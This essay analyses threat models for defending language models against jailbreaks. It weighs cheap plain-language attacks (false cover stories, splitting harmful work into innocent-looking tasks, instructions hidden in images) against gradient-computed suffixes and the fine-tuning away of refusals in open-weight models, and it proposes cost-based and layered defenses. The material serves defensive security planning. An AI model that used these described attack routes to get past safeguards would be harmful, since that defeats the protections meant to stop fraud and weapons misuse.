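Defenders of a language model have limited time and must choose which attacks to prepare for. Security engineers make that choice with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. Past misuse suggests that attackers take the easiest route that works. So far that has been prompts written in ordinary language, so defenders should study and block those first. This is good advice for most products, but it isn't enough for a few of the most dangerous uses.

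### Do attackers take the cheapest route?

The best evidence that they do comes from ordinary hacking. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, note that attacks on the web exploit only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. They argue that writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work however many computers it is used on, so an attacker with one working exploit gains little from a second until the first stops working. If so, successive attacks on a computer should often use the same flaw, and almost never two different flaws in the same version of a program. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported the model's predictions.

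The model covers people who attack large numbers of computers at once, not specialists who pick a few valuable targets. The data also predate coding agents, which reduce the fixed cost the explanation depends on.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives an economic reason for the same behavior. An attacker who wants money needs the average gain *G* over all attempts, including failures, to exceed the average cost *C*:

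E[*G*] − *C* > 0

Attackers' gains are often small. Herley cites a report that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft report, guessing a password from a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

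The misuse reports support the second premise, that ordinary language has been the easy way to jailbreak models, and it still works. In the Cisco tests described earlier, 7.9% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against even the most resistant closed model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The models ranked differently on single prompts than on conversations, so a company that chooses a model by its single-prompt score may not get the one that best resists multi-turn attacks.

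Microsoft's red team reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations. One lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the team put the instructions in an image. They also noted that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes. However, the paper gives no success rates for the two kinds of attack, and part of its case rests on the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, so its support isn't entirely independent.

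### Does "most common" mean "first"?

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A defender should rank defenses by how much harm they prevent for their cost, rather than by how many attacks they stop. Suppose 10,000 frauds a year do $500 of harm each, or $5 million in total. Suppose also that each year carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm from that attack is $100 million a year, 20 times the harm from fraud, but the logs would probably contain only fraud. These numbers are invented, but a count of past attacks couldn't rule them out.

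However, the size of the harm depends on what the attacker wants, not on how they get it. Someone who wants a biological weapon can also lie in plain English, and would probably try that first. Severe harm is therefore a reason to protect some knowledge more strongly, but not in itself a reason to worry about gradient-based attacks. It does mean the defender has to block more routes, because blocking the easiest few may stop a fraudster but not someone willing to work on the problem for a year.

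Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backward to the ways an attacker could cause it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarize patient records, and the second use is much riskier. They also advise testing the whole product. In one operation, the team attacked a video-processing service through an outdated software component, without having to fool a model.

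### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers still assume that the attacker knows the system, and they usually assume the attacker has large resources too. Nasr and colleagues applied both assumptions to language models. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, however much work it took. In their view, a defense that falls to a cluster of graphics cards running for 24 hours doesn't offer "true complexity-theoretic security", the kind a good cipher has because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computing.

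Cryptography is a very demanding standard for jailbreak defenses. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the defender. Nobody has found a similarly easy way to strengthen refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If every current model fails to meet the standard, it can't help a company choose between two imperfect defenses.

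Herley makes the related objection that if a defense must stop every attack, stopping most of them is worth nothing, which is absurd. Most people ignore most security advice, yet are not regularly harmed. With two billion internet users and far fewer attackers, most users can't each face the determined opponent that the traditional threat model assumes.

That last point doesn't apply to chatbots. Herley was describing many defenders and few attackers, whereas a popular chatbot is a single target that every attacker can reach. If one skilled person breaks it and posts the method, thousands of others can use it. The profit constraint still applies, because a fraudster has no reason to use a method that costs more than the fraud earns.

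A defender should nearly always assume that attackers know how the defense works, because they can easily find out by reading papers, comparing notes on forums, or experimenting. But attackers' budgets vary enormously, from a petty fraudster's to a government's, so a threat model should state the budget it assumes instead of always assuming the maximum.

### What happens when the cheap route closes

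If defenses blocked human-written jailbreaks, attackers might switch to gradient-based ones, a shift criminologists call displacement. Allodi and colleagues' model predicts this, since its attackers adopt a new exploit once the old one is no longer profitable. Bullwinkel and colleagues think jailbreaks currently take so few resources that "real-world adversaries usually do not use expensive attacks". If they are right, better defenses against jailbreaks in ordinary language would remove the main reason gradient-based ones are rare.

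How many attackers would switch depends on how much they value a success and what alternatives they have. In the invented cost table earlier, a success cost $2.50 with a cover story and $21 with a suffix that soon stops working. Suppose it costs $6 with an uncensored model. If a company makes cover stories useless, an attacker who values a success at $5 gives up, and one who values it at $10 moves to the uncensored model. Only an attacker who needs a leading closed model and values a success at more than $21 has a reason to compute a suffix. Even that attacker might instead have another model write persuasive prompts, since black-box methods now work about as well.

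The few recorded cases fit this pattern. After a refusal, the hacker using Gemini tried a different story, and Cisco Talos observed an operator switching to an uncensored model. Neither used a gradient-based attack. But these cases can't show what would happen if every easy method were blocked, because the attackers still had easy methods available.

The speed of updates matters too. Allodi and colleagues assume that the number of computers vulnerable to an exploit shrinks gradually:

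*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−λ*t*)

Here *N*₀ is the number of computers vulnerable at the start and λ is the rate at which owners install the fix. If 90% of owners have installed it after six months, about a third of the computers are still vulnerable after three, so an old exploit stays useful for a while. But a company can update its chatbot for everyone at once, and an old jailbreak may stop working overnight. This favors attacks that are easy to replace.

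Displacement is not a good reason to leave the cheap route open. In the example, the attacker with only $5 to gain stopped. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical goal of security as raising the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain, so a defense can do a lot of good without stopping everyone.

### When robustness isn't worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. Such models usually cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model. If all errors cost the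 same and training is free, the robust model is worth having only if

*z* < *A* · *p*

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The result changes if attacks do more harm than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an error on an attack costs *k* times as much, their equation gives

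*z* < *kAp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

Suppose only 1 input in 10,000 is an attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the model can lose 8.6 points. For a chatbot, much of that loss would be refusals of honest requests. The same formula can therefore justify ignoring robustness in one product and giving up a lot of accuracy for it in another.

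Raff and colleagues often prefer to change the system around the model. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a Chinese government tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers suggest registering users in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would protect the office better than a facial recognition model that is harder to fool.

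They make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products. They also expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve everything else, which is the displacement argument. They base their estimates of how likely each attack is on their own judgment. They call white-box attacks impractical against the average company, but that doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

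### Two threat models

A coding assistant and a safeguard against biological weapons show how much the right defense depends on the attacker. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Coding assistant | Safeguard against biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Thousands of petty criminals, mostly with modest skills | One skilled person or a small, determined group |
| **Goal** | Money from scams, spam and stolen passwords | Detailed, correct help with several stages of making a weapon |
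| **Access** | A chat window or coding tool, often through a cheap or stolen account | The same, plus time to study the defenses and any open models they use |
| **Budget** | A few dollars and a few minutes per attempt | Months of work and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| **Likely attack** | False claims of ownership or permission; harmful work split into innocent-looking tasks | Plain language first, then automated search, computed attacks or a trusted person's account |
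| **Tolerable failure rate** | Several percent of attempts, or more if failed attempts cost the attacker an account | About one in a million serious attempts |

The coding assistant doesn't need to stop every lie. It needs to make lying a bad business. As in the earlier cost model, each attempt costs *c* plus *rA*, the chance of losing an account times what the account is worth. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and a success is worth *G*, the attacker loses money on average when

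*q* · *G* < *c* + *r* · *A*

Suppose a successful attack is worth $10 to the attacker and each attempt costs $0.50. If the company never bans anyone, attacks lose money only when the success rate is below 5%. If each attempt carries a 10% chance of losing a $50 account, that threshold rises to 55%. If the attacker uses stolen accounts that cost $5 each, it falls to 10%. Catching abusive accounts and making them hard to replace can therefore matter more than a small improvement in refusals.

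Identity checks help here. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before people can use a model, and comparing customers' behavior with what the company knows about them. A company could also check a specific claim outside the conversation, for example by asking the supposed owner of a server to place a code on it. This would stop many impostors without turning away real owners. Such a check is harder for professional security testers, who attack systems that belong to clients. Talos's Nick Biasini told IT Brew that it is "really tough" to see how to support them while keeping criminals out.

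Monitoring whole accounts can reveal misuse that isn't apparent in a single message. One operator in the Talos files, who was harvesting passwords, had a list of 9,180 target internet addresses belonging to unrelated companies and individuals around the world. A request to test one address might look routine, but hardly anyone has permission to test all of them.

To test the coding assistant, a company could have people of ordinary skill chat with it for as long as they like, using the lies that appear in real logs. The company should measure how often they succeed, how soon it catches their accounts, and how many honest customers it turns away. Running GCG against the model would not measure any of these.

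Such a test would be far too weak for the biological safeguard. If attackers make 10,000 independent serious attempts, keeping the chance of even one success below 1% means the safeguard can fail at most about once per million attempts. Showing this through random testing would take roughly three million tests without a single success, and skilled attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Herley accepts that defending against all attacks is appropriate where this much assurance is needed.

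A better test would give a strong team several months, the best attacker models and full knowledge of the safeguard. The team should try every kind of attack, including gradient-based ones where it can compute gradients, and the company should treat one detailed success as a failure of the safeguard. If the team finds nothing, that is only evidence about what this team could do.

The defenses also differ. Banning an account after the fact deters a spammer who needs it tomorrow, but it is too late once someone has a weapon recipe. The company needs to stop that answer before it reaches the user by filtering the model's output, having people review suspicious cases, and giving only vetted laboratories access to the most dangerous material. Three layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss more than the one in a million expected if they were independent, because an attacker searches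 for requests that get past all of them, and a vetted scientist could be the attacker.

A single chatbot may face both kinds of attacker, so the company needs a separate threat model for each kind of harm, not just one for the product.

### Where gradients are still useful

A gradient-based test gives a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. If it finds no jailbreak, the optimizer may have been too weak, as Carlini and colleagues found in 2023. Developers can give their testers the weights even when attackers can't get them, so the test may reveal a weakness before an outsider finds another way to exploit it.

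Developers can also use optimized attacks as training examples. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all did this to some extent, according to Nasr and colleagues. But adaptive attacks still broke all three defenses, just as readable prompts broke R2D2, the model trained against GCG. Training on suffixes is therefore useful alongside training on human-written jailbreaks, but it is a poor substitute for it.

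With open-weight models, attackers can remove the refusals instead of computing a suffix. If they do this by further training, they also use gradients, but with respect to the weights. So some people who misuse AI do depend on gradients, though usually someone else computed them and uploaded the uncensored model. Before an open release, a developer should measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, because some users will certainly remove them.

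### Removing the knowledge

If a model lacks a dangerous ability, no jailbreak can bring it out. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, before releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

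According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

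A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model's general coding remained strong, with a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

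The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match a closed model from June on three new networks. Moonshot may well have met its own goal, since it promised only not to exceed the best closed models. But a criminal can now download roughly the hacking ability that the leading companies restricted with refusals and account checks five months earlier.

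Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove, because writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing bugs. Few everyday tasks teach a model how to grow a dangerous virus, so removing that knowledge might work better and do less damage to its other abilities, though Moonshot's experiment didn't test this. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in. The developer has to get this right before release, because it can't recall downloaded copies. AISI has called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
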